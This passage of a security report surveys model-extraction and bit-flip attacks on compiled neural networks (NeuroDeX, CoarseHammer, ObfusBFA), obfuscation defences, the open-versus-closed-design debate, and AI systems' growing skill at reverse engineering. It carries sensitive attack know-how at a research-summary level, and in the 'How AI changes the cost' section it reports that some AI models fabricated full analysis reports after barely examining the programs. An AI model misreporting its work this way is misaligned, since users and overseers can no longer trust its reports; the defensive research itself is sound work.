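Quantisation, which stores weights as small integers to save memory and time, hindered NeuroDeX more than optimisation did. NeuroDeX could copy the integers, but it couldn't always identify which multiplications in the code applied the scales that convert them back to real-valued weights. Where each layer had its own scale, NeuroDeX kept the copied weights fixed and trained only the missing scales, using the original program's outputs for 5,000 images.

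Across the eight quantised programs, the copies chose the same label as the original for 72% of images on average. Every copy of a network with separate scales agreed on at least 73% of images, but one copy of a network with a single shared scale agreed on only 26.4%. Even that is a serious leak, because a network with the right structure, trained from scratch on the same 5,000 images, agreed on no more than 0.6%. An attacker who had already put the Edge TPU's weights in order might be able to learn its missing rescaling constants in the same way.

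In three Glow programs, GPT-4o mini identified only about a third of the operators, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 identified at least 96%, so better language models will probably reduce the remaining errors. NeuroDeX doesn't yet handle language models as targets. The NeuroDeX paper says obfuscation could make the tool's reading of the code ineffective, but it doesn't test this.

### Flattening the control flow

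General-purpose obfuscators offer little protection. Zhong and colleagues applied four of them to six networks, and an extended version of BTD still recovered 98.5% of the operators. The attack records one run of the program and works backwards from an output, discarding every instruction that didn't contribute to it. This removes most of the misleading code.

FlatD adapts control-flow flattening, a standard obfuscation technique, to neural networks. The program for a ReLU applied to a list of numbers is a simple loop that checks whether any numbers remain, replaces the next one with zero if it is negative, and returns to the check. Flattening cuts this loop into numbered blocks and adds a dispatcher, a piece of code that jumps to whichever block a variable specifies. Each block sets the variable and returns to the dispatcher, so the original loop no longer appears in a diagram of the program.

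With ordinary flattening, an analyst can rebuild the loop from the block numbers. If the first block can set the variable only to 1 or 5, block 1 or block 5 must run next. FlatD replaces the visible numbers with hashes that include a secret value, encodes the table of block addresses, and copies the dispatcher into every block.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested FlatD on nine models. They report that it resists decompilers better than the flattening in O-LLVM, a widely used obfuscator, and that the programs it produces are always smaller and usually run at a similar speed.

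FlatD mainly defends against people who read the program without running it. A running program still has to find the real address of each block and execute the ReLU's steps in their original order, so a recording of the run contains them. Zhong and colleagues defeated O-LLVM's flattening this way. They didn't test FlatD, but its hashes hide only which block runs next and leave the arithmetic inside each block exposed.

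### Fake operators and reordered loops

Zhong and colleagues built NeuroShield to disrupt the recorded run itself. It merges several complex operators, such as two convolutions, into one function. It also reorders a convolution's loops so that the program adds one product to every output before adding the next product to any of them. As a result, a recording that stops when the first output is ready includes most of the work for all the others.

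NeuroShield's third technique adds operators that the program should never run. Suppose one number inside the network always stayed between 1.5 and 2.5 on the training data. The program checks this number before the real ReLU and runs a fake addition if it is below 1.5 or a fake convolution if it is above 2.5. Both branches are possible, so an analysis tool can't dismiss them as easily as branches whose condition is always false.

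An unusual input can therefore make the model take the wrong branch. ESM, a network that analyses protein sequences, had a number outside its recorded range for 4.04% of test inputs, and its accuracy fell from 89.31% to 85.96%. The other five networks lost less than half a percentage point. NeuroShield can widen the ranges to reduce this risk, but developers should probably test rare inputs separately where they matter, as in medicine.

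### Tangling the arithmetic

Another technique, mixed Boolean-arithmetic obfuscation, replaces a simple calculation with an equivalent one that combines arithmetic with operations on individual bits. For whole numbers:

x + y = (x ⊕ y) + 2 × (x ∧ y)

Here ⊕ gives a 1 wherever the two numbers' bits differ, and ∧ gives a 1 wherever both bits are 1. If x is 15 (1111 in binary) and y is 6 (0110), then x ⊕ y is 9 (1001) and x ∧ y is 6 (0110). The result is 9 + 2 × 6 = 21, the same as 15 + 6. Real obfuscators use much longer expressions, often with extra variables that don't affect the result.

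This doesn't work directly on floating-point numbers, which most unquantised networks use. Their bits are divided between a sign, an exponent and a fraction, so combining two numbers bit by bit gives meaningless results. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents FLOB, a tool that gets around this by converting each number into a very long whole number, doing the obfuscated calculation, and converting the result back. To add 3.75 and 1.5, for example, it could multiply both by four to get 15 and 6, add them as above, and divide 21 by four to get 5.25.

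FLOB uses 2,240 bits for each number, enough to avoid any extra rounding. In 12,500 tests with different settings and inputs, the obfuscated program's output exactly matched the original's. FLOB also has to break every multiplication into shifts and additions first, which is one reason it is so slow.

| | General obfuscators | NeuroShield | FLOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested against | Extended BTD | Existing decompilation attacks | BTD |
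| Operators recovered | 98.5% | 3.03% (image models), 47.18% (language models) | 4.51% |
| Extra running time | Up to 1,700 times the original | 7.8–36.1% | 10–133 times the original, about 62 on average |
| Program size | Much larger with two of the four | Similar to O-LLVM | Moderate increase |

MobileNet V2 took about 23 milliseconds before obfuscation with FLOB and would take more than two seconds with every floating-point operation protected. Protecting only 10% of the operations adds about 40 times the original running time on average. Hu and colleagues don't say which of these settings produced the 4.51% recovery rate.

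They report that FLOB cuts recovery by about 33 percentage points more than NeuroShield, but that comparison combines image and language models. On image models alone, NeuroShield's recovery rate was slightly lower than FLOB's overall rate, and it added far less delay. FLOB's advantage seems to be mainly on language models, which are usually too large for FLOB's delay to be acceptable.

### Attackers who know the defence

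Low recovery rates against existing tools can be misleading, because an attacker may adapt. *NeuroUnlock* (2022) targeted an earlier obfuscator that altered networks in predictable ways to confuse attackers who measured side channels. A model trained on examples of those alterations learned to reverse them. The paper then proposed making the alterations random, so that there would be no pattern to learn.

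Hu and colleagues tested FLOB against four existing tools, BTD and three that simplify tangled expressions, and don't describe adapting any of them to FLOB. Zhong and colleagues had to add support for more instructions to BTD before it could defeat the general obfuscators, so BTD's failure against FLOB may partly reflect missing features.

An attacker who knew FLOB's design could look for the code that converts numbers to the long format and back. In Hu and colleagues' example, separate functions perform these conversions before and after the obfuscated calculation. Someone who recorded 3.75 and 1.5 going in and 5.25 coming out could probably guess that the code between them performs addition, without having to untangle it. FLOB's developers could make the conversions harder to find, but the program still has to perform them.

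NeuroShield's fake operators also look vulnerable to a modified attack. Zhong and colleagues' extended version of BTD feeds random numbers to each function, which could easily trigger the fake branches. If an attacker instead ran the whole program on ordinary photographs, it would almost always follow the real branches. That wouldn't separate the merged operators or restore the order of the loops, so NeuroShield might still protect models reasonably well.

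XSMIR, one of the three simplification tools, ignores the code and uses only its inputs and outputs. Hu and colleagues tested it on 200 expressions from real networks. With the mildest obfuscation, it recovered 36.2% of them, compared with 57.1% and 64.7% for the two tools that analyse the expression itself. As the obfuscation grew stronger, the other two tools' success rates fell clearly, while XSMIR's stayed fairly stable. XSMIR had only 60 seconds for each expression, while the others had an hour or more.

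Hu and colleagues didn't test NeuroScope, which Wu and colleagues designed to identify whole operators from the numbers in memory, but they expect FLOB's complicated use of memory to hinder it. FLOB may hinder the step that finds the right memory areas. But it converts its results back to ordinary numbers, so a ReLU's input and output, once found, are the same as they would be without obfuscation. NeuroShield's merged operators might be harder for NeuroScope to identify, because it has no training examples of two convolutions treated as one.

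A defence would have to change the numbers themselves to stop such methods reliably. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier tool, DynaMO, that disguises the data at the start of a calculation and restores the results at the end. It works only for linear operations such as convolutions, not for steps like softmax.

### Flipping bits in a model

Some attackers want to corrupt a model's answers rather than copy the model. In a bit-flip attack, they change a few bits in the computer's memory. They usually do this with Rowhammer, which accesses certain rows of memory so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and changes some of their bits. The attacker only needs to run an ordinary program on the same machine as the model, as another customer of a shared server might.

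Most earlier attacks looked for the bits that would do the most damage if flipped, which required the model's weights and some test data. The attacker also had to find memory cells that would flip in exactly the right places.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes CoarseHammer, an attack that needs neither the weights nor precise flips. When developers quantise a network, they store most weights in 8 bits or fewer but keep a few small groups of numbers at higher precision, such as the biases of an image network or the normalisation weights of a language model. CoarseHammer exploits these higher-precision groups.

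If an 8-bit weight and a 32-bit bias both have the stored value 5, flipping the highest bit changes the weight to −123 and the bias to −2,147,483,643. In ResNet18, a single random bit flip among the high-precision numbers reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while one among the 8-bit weights usually had no effect.

The attacker can find these numbers without knowing their values, but has to know the network's structure. Abumandour and colleagues assume the attacker has already recovered the structure, and cite decompilers such as BTD and DnD as possible ways to do so. An obfuscator that hides the structure could therefore make the attack harder, even though hiding the weights would not.

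The tests covered five convolutional networks for images, one for spoken commands, and four language models, all on a server with an Intel processor and ordinary DDR4 memory. The attacking program had no special privileges and no access to the model file. After the attack, the median accuracy of all ten models was within 2.2 percentage points of guessing. ResNet50 fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, and Llama-3.2-3B fell from 62.2% to 25%, which is chance on four-option questions. Once the attacker had found suitable memory cells, an attack took 24 to 32 seconds.

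The server's memory was quite vulnerable, with about 37 flippable bits per million in the area examined most closely. To test the attack on less vulnerable memory, the researchers simulated chips with only 0.01 flippable bits per million. CoarseHammer still reduced models to guessing in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks never did.

The difference comes largely from how many bits the attacker can use. If each bit is flippable with probability p and the attacker has n chances to hit a useful one, the probability of at least one hit is:

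P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The simulated attacker searched 262,144 pages of memory, and each candidate bit had a 0.00000001 chance of success. If only one exact bit in a page will do, each page offers one chance, and the attack has about a 0.26% chance of succeeding overall. If any of 2,000 bits in a page will do, the number of chances rises to about 524 million and the overall chance of success to 99.5%. An earlier attack that needed 28 exact bits would have almost no chance of succeeding.

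CoarseHammer can't reach data that an accelerator keeps in its own memory. This would protect a small model whose weights fit on the Edge TPU chip from this attack, but not while they are in the host's memory waiting to be loaded.

### Flipping bits in the code

An attacker can also flip bits in a compiled model's instructions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this to programs from neural network compilers in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*. On x86 processors, the short "jump if equal" instruction begins with the byte 74 in hexadecimal and "jump if not equal" with 75, so flipping a single bit can reverse a decision. According to Abumandour and colleagues, this attack requires knowing the model's structure but not its weights.

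Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, repeated this kind of attack on three networks compiled with TVM. They found 72 vulnerable bits in the program for ResNet50. On average, flipping them reduced its accuracy from 85% to 21.25%.

They also examined OpenBLAS, a public library of mathematical routines that many networks use. It contains 154,554 conditional jumps. Reversing 85 of them reduced ResNet50's accuracy, and reversing another 148 caused crashes or long delays. An attacker can search a public library on their own computer, so a model would be exposed to the attack even if its structure and weights stayed secret.

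*BitShield* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that defences designed for models in frameworks such as PyTorch fail to protect compiled programs. Its own defence monitors a compiled program as it runs and stops the program if its behaviour moves outside a set range.

### Moving the vulnerable bits

ObfusBFA uses obfuscation to protect a model's operation rather than its contents. It adds a random number of instructions that do nothing, or extra layers and neurons that don't affect the answer, such as a layer that multiplies its input by one. These additions move everything after them, so a bit flip aimed at a known position lands somewhere else, where it usually does no harm.

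The protection worked well against the attacks that Yan and colleagues tested. All three compiled networks returned to their original accuracy, while running time increased by at most 4.45% and program size by at most 10.69%. Attacks on weights reduced an undefended ResNet20's accuracy from 85.36% to 11.46%, but the protected version kept 82.53%. Attacks that tried to cause a particular mistake succeeded at least 76% of the time without protection and between 0% and 21.4% of the time with it.

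Unlike Hu and colleagues, Yan and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how the defence, ObfusBFA, worked. The attacker didn't know its random numbers, which Yan and colleagues compare to a cryptographic key, and tried to compensate by flipping more bits around each expected position. Flipping more bits in the code caused more crashes and delays but didn't reduce accuracy in the programs that kept running. Flipping more bits in the weights reduced ResNet32's accuracy to about 75%, from 84.38% before any attack. Because the accuracy results leave out crashes, they make the defence look better than it is for someone who needs the model to keep running, for example in a car.

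The test also assumed that the attacker couldn't obtain the protected program. Yan and colleagues suggest replacing it with a newly randomised version about every ten minutes, before an attacker can analyse it and flip the right bits. Compiling a new version of the library takes less than a second. But CoarseHammer's attacks took about half a minute, so ten minutes may be too long.

Abumandour and colleagues argue that ObfusBFA wouldn't stop CoarseHammer, because the defense relies on random flips doing little harm, and CoarseHammer can use almost any flip in the sensitive numbers. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. A CoarseHammer attacker predicts where these numbers will be by loading a dummy model with the same structure, and ObfusBFA's random layers and neurons could make that prediction wrong.

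They did test two other defences. Limiting the values that each layer can produce did not change CoarseHammer's success rate on any of the six convolutional networks. Aegis, which adds several possible exits to a network and chooses among them at random, raised the median number of flips needed to ruin ResNet18 from four to six.

### When hidden weights don't protect a model

Hiding a model's weights protects it from tampering only if the attacker needs the weights to choose a harmful change. An attacker usually needs them to get a precise result, such as a backdoor that responds to one image, but can often stop the model from working by using its structure, its program code or a shared library instead.

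Hiding the weights may also protect a model less if it is a modified version of a public one. Abumandour and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Invisible Hands, that finds the most sensitive weights in a public language model and flips the corresponding bits in a private model with the same structure.

To prevent these attacks, a system must stop or detect changes to memory. Citadel keeps different programs' data physically apart and uses 7.2% more memory on average. ZebRAM surrounds data with unused memory rows but can need up to 50% more memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode detects changes to data on its way to the GPU, but not to numbers stored in an ordinary server's memory.

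Regularly checking the most sensitive numbers might add less overhead. They take up less than 10% of the bits in each of the six convolutional networks that Abumandour and colleagues attacked, and less than 0.04% in the language models. Many existing checks protect only the ordinary weights, partly because their designers thought the smaller groups of numbers were too hard to hit.

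## The arguments for and against secrecy, tested on the cases

Armies argued over secret designs long before chip makers did. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could rely on for years. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. The third includes being able to change the key at will. Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, code books or machines that make up the system. An army has to give these to many people, and the enemy could capture them in any battle. He wanted the French army to adopt only a method that it could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were free to copy.

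A closed accelerator's format is more like a code book than a key. An analyst doesn't have to steal anything to study it, because the manufacturer sells the chip to anyone and often gives the compiler away.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned the principle into a general rule for computers, called open design. Shostack quotes it in *Friday Star Wars*: "The mechanisms should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers". They should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect. Many reviewers can then examine the design without weakening the protection, and sceptical users can check it for themselves. Customers of NVIDIA's confidential computing mode can't fully check it, because the software that handles their data is closed.

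Soldiers still hide their defences, often with good reason. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, illustrates the limits of this with a pit covered by leaves. A trespasser may fall into it once, but anyone who survives or watches will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. Hiding a defence therefore works best if each attacker gets only one try, learns little from it and can't pass on the lesson. Mass-market software usually meets none of these conditions. If a designer puts traps on 11 of 12 routes into a program, an attacker with one try would probably be caught, but an attacker with many copies of the program can try every route.

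In a 2004 exchange on the Full Disclosure mailing list, Dave Aitel objected that a hacker doesn't need many copies of a program, because one copy can run any number of times. Swire replied that some attackers lack steady access, for example when the program runs on someone else's computer. This reply is weaker than it seems for accelerators, because a thief who has only a few minutes with a hospital's scanner can spend months beforehand studying the same chip on a development board.

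*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) also considers how much disclosure helps defenders. An army can tell its own units about a weakness privately and order them to fix it. Publication is more useful when defenders are numerous, independent and hard to reach without also informing attackers. Accelerators fall between these two cases, because Qualcomm could notify phone manufacturers privately but could hardly do the same for every app developer and independent researcher.

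### Replacing a key and replacing a format

The owner of a leaked key can generate a new one for future encryption, and NVIDIA's confidential mode already uses temporary keys for each session. An accelerator's format is harder to replace because it is built into the chip's circuits and every file compiled for it. The manufacturer would usually have to design a new chip, customers would have to buy it, and developers would have to recompile their models. Apple moves fields around between generations of the Neural Engine, but an analyst who has decoded one generation can adjust to the next.

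Replacing a key can be difficult, and a new key doesn't protect a model that a thief has already decrypted. Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys a deceptive advantage that an army shouldn't count on during a long campaign. Two of the cases support this warning. Apple left a readable copy of the Face ID network's key in an iPhone's firmware, and the TEE.fail attack extracted a key that Intel's processors use to sign attestation reports. A key protects a model only if the device keeps the key safe and the owner has a practical way to replace it.

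Obfuscation can work a little like a key if a tool rewrites each copy differently. Swire similarly suggests that the defender fill in old pits and dig new ones between attacks. ObfusBFA makes this kind of change when it moves a model's vulnerable bits to new random positions.

### When secrecy slows testers as well as attackers

Closed code makes flaws harder to find for attackers and for the people who would report them. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, shows that the two effects can cancel out. The argument starts from a standard result about software testing. Testers find the obvious flaws first, so progress slows as the remaining ones get rarer. After t hours of testing and repair, the rate at which further searching turns up flaws is about:

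rate = K ÷ t

The better the code was to begin with, the lower K is. Suppose hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Attackers then search at 1/λ of their former speed, but the testers before them have also done only 1/λ as much effective work. The two factors cancel, so the rate is still K ÷ t.

The balance changes if secrecy slows only one side. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. With K = 100, t = 10,000 hours and λ = 5, the results are:

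| Who is slowed | Calculation | Flaws found per hour of attack | Average search for one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, or neither | 100 ÷ 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 hours |
| Only attackers | 100 ÷ (5 × 10,000) | 0.002 | 500 hours |
| Only testers | 100 ÷ (10,000 ÷ 5) | 0.05 | 20 hours |

Manufacturers can argue that they belong in the second row because their own staff can read the source code and outsiders can't. In that case, publishing the code would have to raise effective testing from 10,000 hours to 50,000 just to offset the help it gives attackers. Easily visible flaws stayed in the generated code of the open-source Hexagon library, which suggests that publication doesn't automatically bring that much testing.

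Legal restrictions make the situation in the third row more likely, because a ban on reverse engineering may stop a university researcher but is unlikely to stop a criminal or a foreign intelligence service.

Anderson's result also assumes that flaws are independent and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. Accelerator software fits neither assumption well. Qualcomm's development kit copied one faulty check into many companies' libraries, and Qualcomm took about five months to notify phone manufacturers.

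An obscure product can look safer than it is when finding one flaw leads people to others. Anderson describes the cryptographic processors that banks use to protect PINs, which had existed for about 20 years while few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Closed accelerators are similarly specialised, so a lack of published flaws in one is weak evidence that it has few.

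Rare flaws favour the attacker whether the code is open or closed. In one of Anderson's examples, a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one flaw and can expect to find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has about a 0.1% chance of having found that flaw first.

The cancellation depends on flaws being repaired, so it doesn't apply to model theft. A tester who finds a flaw in a driver helps the manufacturer fix it, but an analyst who decodes a file format doesn't help anyone make it secret again. Secrecy therefore slows a thief and does little harm to the model's owner, at least until someone decodes the format.

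### The cost of each stolen model

How long that advantage lasts depends on how many thieves can share the work. The average cost of stealing a model is:

cost per model = F ÷ n + v

F is the one-time work of decoding the format, n is the number of models attacked with the results, and v is the extra work on each model.

Suppose, using invented numbers rather than figures from the cases, that decoding a format takes 600 hours and each model then takes 20. If every device also had its own key, and extracting it took 200 hours, the time per model, v, would rise from 20 to 220 hours.

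| | One model | Thirty models |
|---|---|---|
| Secret format | 620 hours | 40 hours each |
| Secret format and separate keys | 820 hours | 240 hours each |

For a single model, the secret format is a bigger obstacle than the key. Across thirty models, the format adds only 20 hours to each theft, while the keys still add 200 hours to each. A thief willing to spend at most 100 hours per model would find unencrypted models worth attacking if there were at least eight, but would never find encrypted ones worth it.

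Different groups could carry out the thirty thefts. If the first analyst publishes the format, everyone else can skip the work counted in F and needs only 20 hours.

The attack on NVIDIA's older graphics cards comes closest to this pattern. The attackers built a dictionary of commands once for each card and software library, then reused it on every network. TPUXtract, by contrast, requires new recordings for every layer of every network. Having to repeat these physical recordings gives the model more lasting protection than the secret instruction set does.

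The formula leaves out the risk of failure. A thief doesn't know F in advance, and some will give up on a format they could have decoded in another month. It also counts all hours equally, although three hours of automatic recording cost far less than three hours of an expert's time.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What was secret | What revealed it | What outsiders recovered | What stayed hidden | Effort |
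|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge TPU files | Instruction set | File comparisons, open runtime code, patents | Package layout and some instructions | Layer settings and rescaling constants | Two small projects, hours unpublished |
| Edge TPU emissions | Model structure | Electromagnetic recordings | 18 public networks, with some connections assumed | Weights | About 3 hours per layer |
| NVIDIA Jetson Nano | Weights | Electromagnetic recordings | 9,564 parameters | Most of the network's weights | 10 days of recording, plus computing time |
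| NXP DeepViewRT | Model format | CPU fallback and a debugger | 58 operators | Weights, which nobody tried to recover | Hours unpublished |
| Apple Neural Engine | Instruction set and software design | Decompiling, tracing and test programs | Program format and much of the compiler's design | Names of individual hardware registers | One researcher, Bryngelson, without outside funding |
| Apple NeuralHash | Network and weights | Files on ordinary Macs | The whole network | Nothing needed to run it | One developer, within weeks of Apple's announcement |
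| Older NVIDIA GPUs | Command format | Unencrypted bus traffic | Whole networks, with weights | Only layers used in training | 5–17 minutes per network after preparation |
| NVIDIA H100 | Keys and closed software | Open driver code and experiments | Queue information and rough timings | Models, prompts and keys | One research team, hours unpublished |
| Qualcomm Hexagon | Library source code | An emulator and a fuzzer | About 400 crashes, some exploitable | Any flaws the fuzzer missed | Probably weeks, once an emulator existed |
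| Binaries protected by NeuroShield | Model structure | Existing decompilers | 3% of operators in image models, 47% in language models | Most of the structure | No attack designed for this defence |

Only the Edge TPU file projects and the Apple Neural Engine study set out to decode an accelerator's instruction set, and neither has led to a published theft of a private model. The researchers who recovered whole networks from NeuralHash and NVIDIA's older cards found the weights unencrypted and didn't have to understand the processor's instructions. Of the secrets in the table, the H100's keys held up best.

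The table lists mostly published successes, so it can't show how often attacks fail. Researchers seldom write papers about formats they couldn't decode, and successful thieves have good reason not to disclose their work. The effort column is also incomplete, because few of the researchers recorded their hours.

### The best case for secrecy

A secret format can delay attackers for years. Google announced the Edge TPU boards in July 2018, and the projects studying their file format still couldn't read a network's layer settings in 2026. Many commercial models would be out of date by then.

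Kerckhoffs heard a similar argument from officers who thought a cipher needed to last only three or four hours, because orders soon lose their value. He replied that some messages stay important for longer, and that after breaking one message, the enemy can instantly read every later one in the same key. Accelerators have the same problem, because the delay begins when the chip goes on sale, not when a developer releases a model. The delay therefore doesn't protect a model released after someone publishes the format.

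Lack of interest also explains some of the delay in reverse engineering the Edge TPU. Anderson describes how students in Germany put a great deal of energy into breaking Sky TV's encryption in the early 1990s, because they could no longer legally watch the channel that showed *Star Trek*. NeuralHash likewise attracted wide attention only after Apple announced a controversial use for it. A developer therefore can't assume that a format will stay secret as long for a valuable or unpopular model as it did for a neglected one.

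Secrecy can also reduce the number of people able to attack. Few people can decompile a compiler or trace a kernel, and a casual thief may move on to an easier target. This protection lasts until a skilled analyst publishes a tool, as maderix did for Apple's M4.

Keeping a flaw secret until the manufacturer distributes a fix is easier to justify. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way, and finds that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. This supports temporary secrecy about a particular flaw, but it doesn't show that publishing an instruction set has the same effect.

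The most moderate argument for secrecy is that a secret format does no harm as an extra layer on top of encryption. But it hinders only a thief who wants to do more with the decrypted file than run it on the same kind of chip. Randomised obfuscation is a better extra layer for most developers because it adds to the work of attacking each model, whereas a secret format adds work that an attacker only has to do once. NeuroShield uses this approach and slows the model moderately, but it has not yet been tested against a published attack tailored to it.

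### The best case against secrecy

Attackers often don't need to learn the secret. NeuroScope never decoded NXP's file format, TPUXtract worked without knowledge of the Edge TPU's instruction set, and Pastuszak used an encrypted Core ML model by calling it through the app. An unpublished format protects a developer against one method of attack but leaves several others open.

Secrecy also hinders people who aren't trying to steal anything. The team that reviewed NVIDIA's H100 could say least about the closed software that carries customers' weights and data. Phone manufacturers had to wait for Qualcomm to fix its code, and developers of open drivers have to spend months working out what the hardware maker already knows.

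Secrecy can also make a system's owners overconfident. Kerckhoffs thought French officers trusted weak ciphers partly because nobody had published serious work on breaking them. He tells of a coded dispatch that reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the person with the key was away. The minister asked his son, a captain, to try decoding it without the key, and the son read it within hours. A company that has never let outsiders examine its format may have just as little idea of how long it would resist reverse engineering.

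The people who benefit from secrecy are often not the ones who bear its risks. In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire separates security reasons for secrecy from competitive ones. Habana's reason for keeping its compiler closed was competitive. Swire argues that companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more than is good for society. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* describes security technology that serves mainly commercial ends, such as phones that refuse to charge another company's battery. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) note that regulators, researchers and users are all calling for more transparency in AI, while AI developers are comparatively absent.

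The case against secrecy also has limits. Most of the attacks in the table would work just as well on a fully documented chip, so they show that secrecy is insufficient but don't show that it is harmful. A manufacturer could publish its whole instruction set and still leave weights unencrypted on the bus. Publication is most clearly worthwhile for the parts that customers have to trust, such as encryption, attestation and the checks in a driver.

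### How AI changes the cost

People with specialised skills did most of the work in these cases, and AI systems can now do some of it much faster. Claude helped maderix reverse-engineer the M4's Neural Engine, and NeuroDeX uses a language model to identify operators.

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa et al., 2026) provides the most direct comparison with human experts. Nine AI models analysed two small compiled programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. One program used a custom communication protocol, and the other managed encrypted files. The models worked with IDA Pro, a standard tool for reading machine code, and could not run the programs. A seven-point checklist measured how much each had understood.

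| | Protocol program | File manager | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 points | 5.5 points | 75 and 47 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 | About 11 minutes on each program, averaged over the three AI models |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 | |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 | |

The three strongest models matched the best people and were 4.2 to 7.2 times as fast. The other six did much worse, and some made up a full report after barely looking at the program. Kimi K3's weights are public, so an attacker can run it with no company in a position to refuse the request or notice the misuse.

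To test how much access to source code matters, the researchers also gave the models the original source code instead of decompiled code. The three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed no statistically significant improvement. However, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 were already close to full marks on the protocol program, so source code could hardly have helped them there. A harder program might still show a large difference, so the result does not establish that λ has fallen to 1 and closed code no longer slows a good AI system.

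Size is another obstacle. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that between 1.9% and 39.1% of them, depending on the type, were too big for a model to read at once, even one that can take in a million tokens (short pieces of text). Apple's Neural Engine compiler came to 4.1 million lines when decompiled. At a rough ten tokens per line, that is about 40 times what such a model can read at once. An AI system would have to choose what to read and keep track of what it had learned, as a person does.

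Models also still struggle to understand hard programs. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles. On the harder ones, the models could usually map the program's structure but got stuck working out what it did. Few of these attempts succeeded when the models had more time or a larger budget. The models could also recite the answers to some well-known puzzles from memory, which won't help with an accelerator that nobody has described. Newer models have appeared since both studies, so these findings may already be out of date.

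AI probably helps less with an accelerator's own instructions than with the software around the accelerator. The weaker models in Doria and colleagues' study improved greatly when given a whole program in decompiled form, but not when given only its raw machine instructions. A runtime library or driver usually runs on an ordinary processor, for which good decompilers exist. The Edge TPU has no public decompiler, and an analyst would first have to work out what its instructions mean. AI could still speed up that work by generating test networks and comparing the results, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how much.

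Suppose AI makes the decoding and the work on each model five times as fast, but doesn't help with extracting keys from devices, which may require physical access. The illustrative 600 hours for decoding and 20 hours for each model become 120 and 4. For thirty models without separate keys, the average work per model falls from 40 hours to 8. With separate keys, it falls only from 240 hours to 208. AI therefore weakens a secret format much more than a well-protected key, although it could also help attackers find mistakes in how a device stores its keys.

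### AI in the search for flaws

Closed code already gives limited protection against AI systems that look for security flaws. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) built SLYP, a system they tested on Windows components without using source code. It found all 64 vulnerable functions in the test set, while the best conventional tool found at most 35. General-purpose coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, missed up to 15. SLYP also produced a working demonstration for 67.5% of cases, while the coding agents in their default form produced none.

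SLYP has since found 39 previously unknown flaws, including eight in kernel drivers, the same kind of software that controls an accelerator. The researchers reported all of them to Microsoft and received $203,000 in rewards, or about $5,200 per flaw, but an attacker with a similar system could have kept the flaws secret.

Firmware seems to be harder for AI agents to analyze. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that searched for flaws in small embedded devices by first studying the source code of open-source components, then checking whether the same weaknesses were reachable in the device. Without that source code and a way to test its ideas, the agent mostly produced guesses that were difficult to confirm and often wrong. For example, it wrongly reported blank Bluetooth keys in the firmware as an encryption flaw. An accelerator's firmware may have no similar open-source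 code to start from, so secrecy could still slow AI systems considerably there.

Manufacturers don't face this difficulty with their own products. *Mjolnir* (2026) presents AI agents that search the source code of a root of trust, the part of a chip that checks the rest of its software at start-up. The agents receive the project's security requirements and use its test equipment to reproduce each suspected flaw. They found previously unknown bugs in products already in use. A company with closed firmware could run the same kind of search privately, without giving attackers its source code.

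In Anderson's model, AI can therefore help both sides. If AI reduced λ from 5 to 1.5 for attackers, the rate in the attackers-only example would rise from 0.002 flaws per hour to about 0.0067. If the manufacturer also used AI to do four times as much effective testing, the rate would fall to about 0.0017, slightly below the original rate. This assumes the manufacturer repairs every flaw it finds and the repairs reach users.
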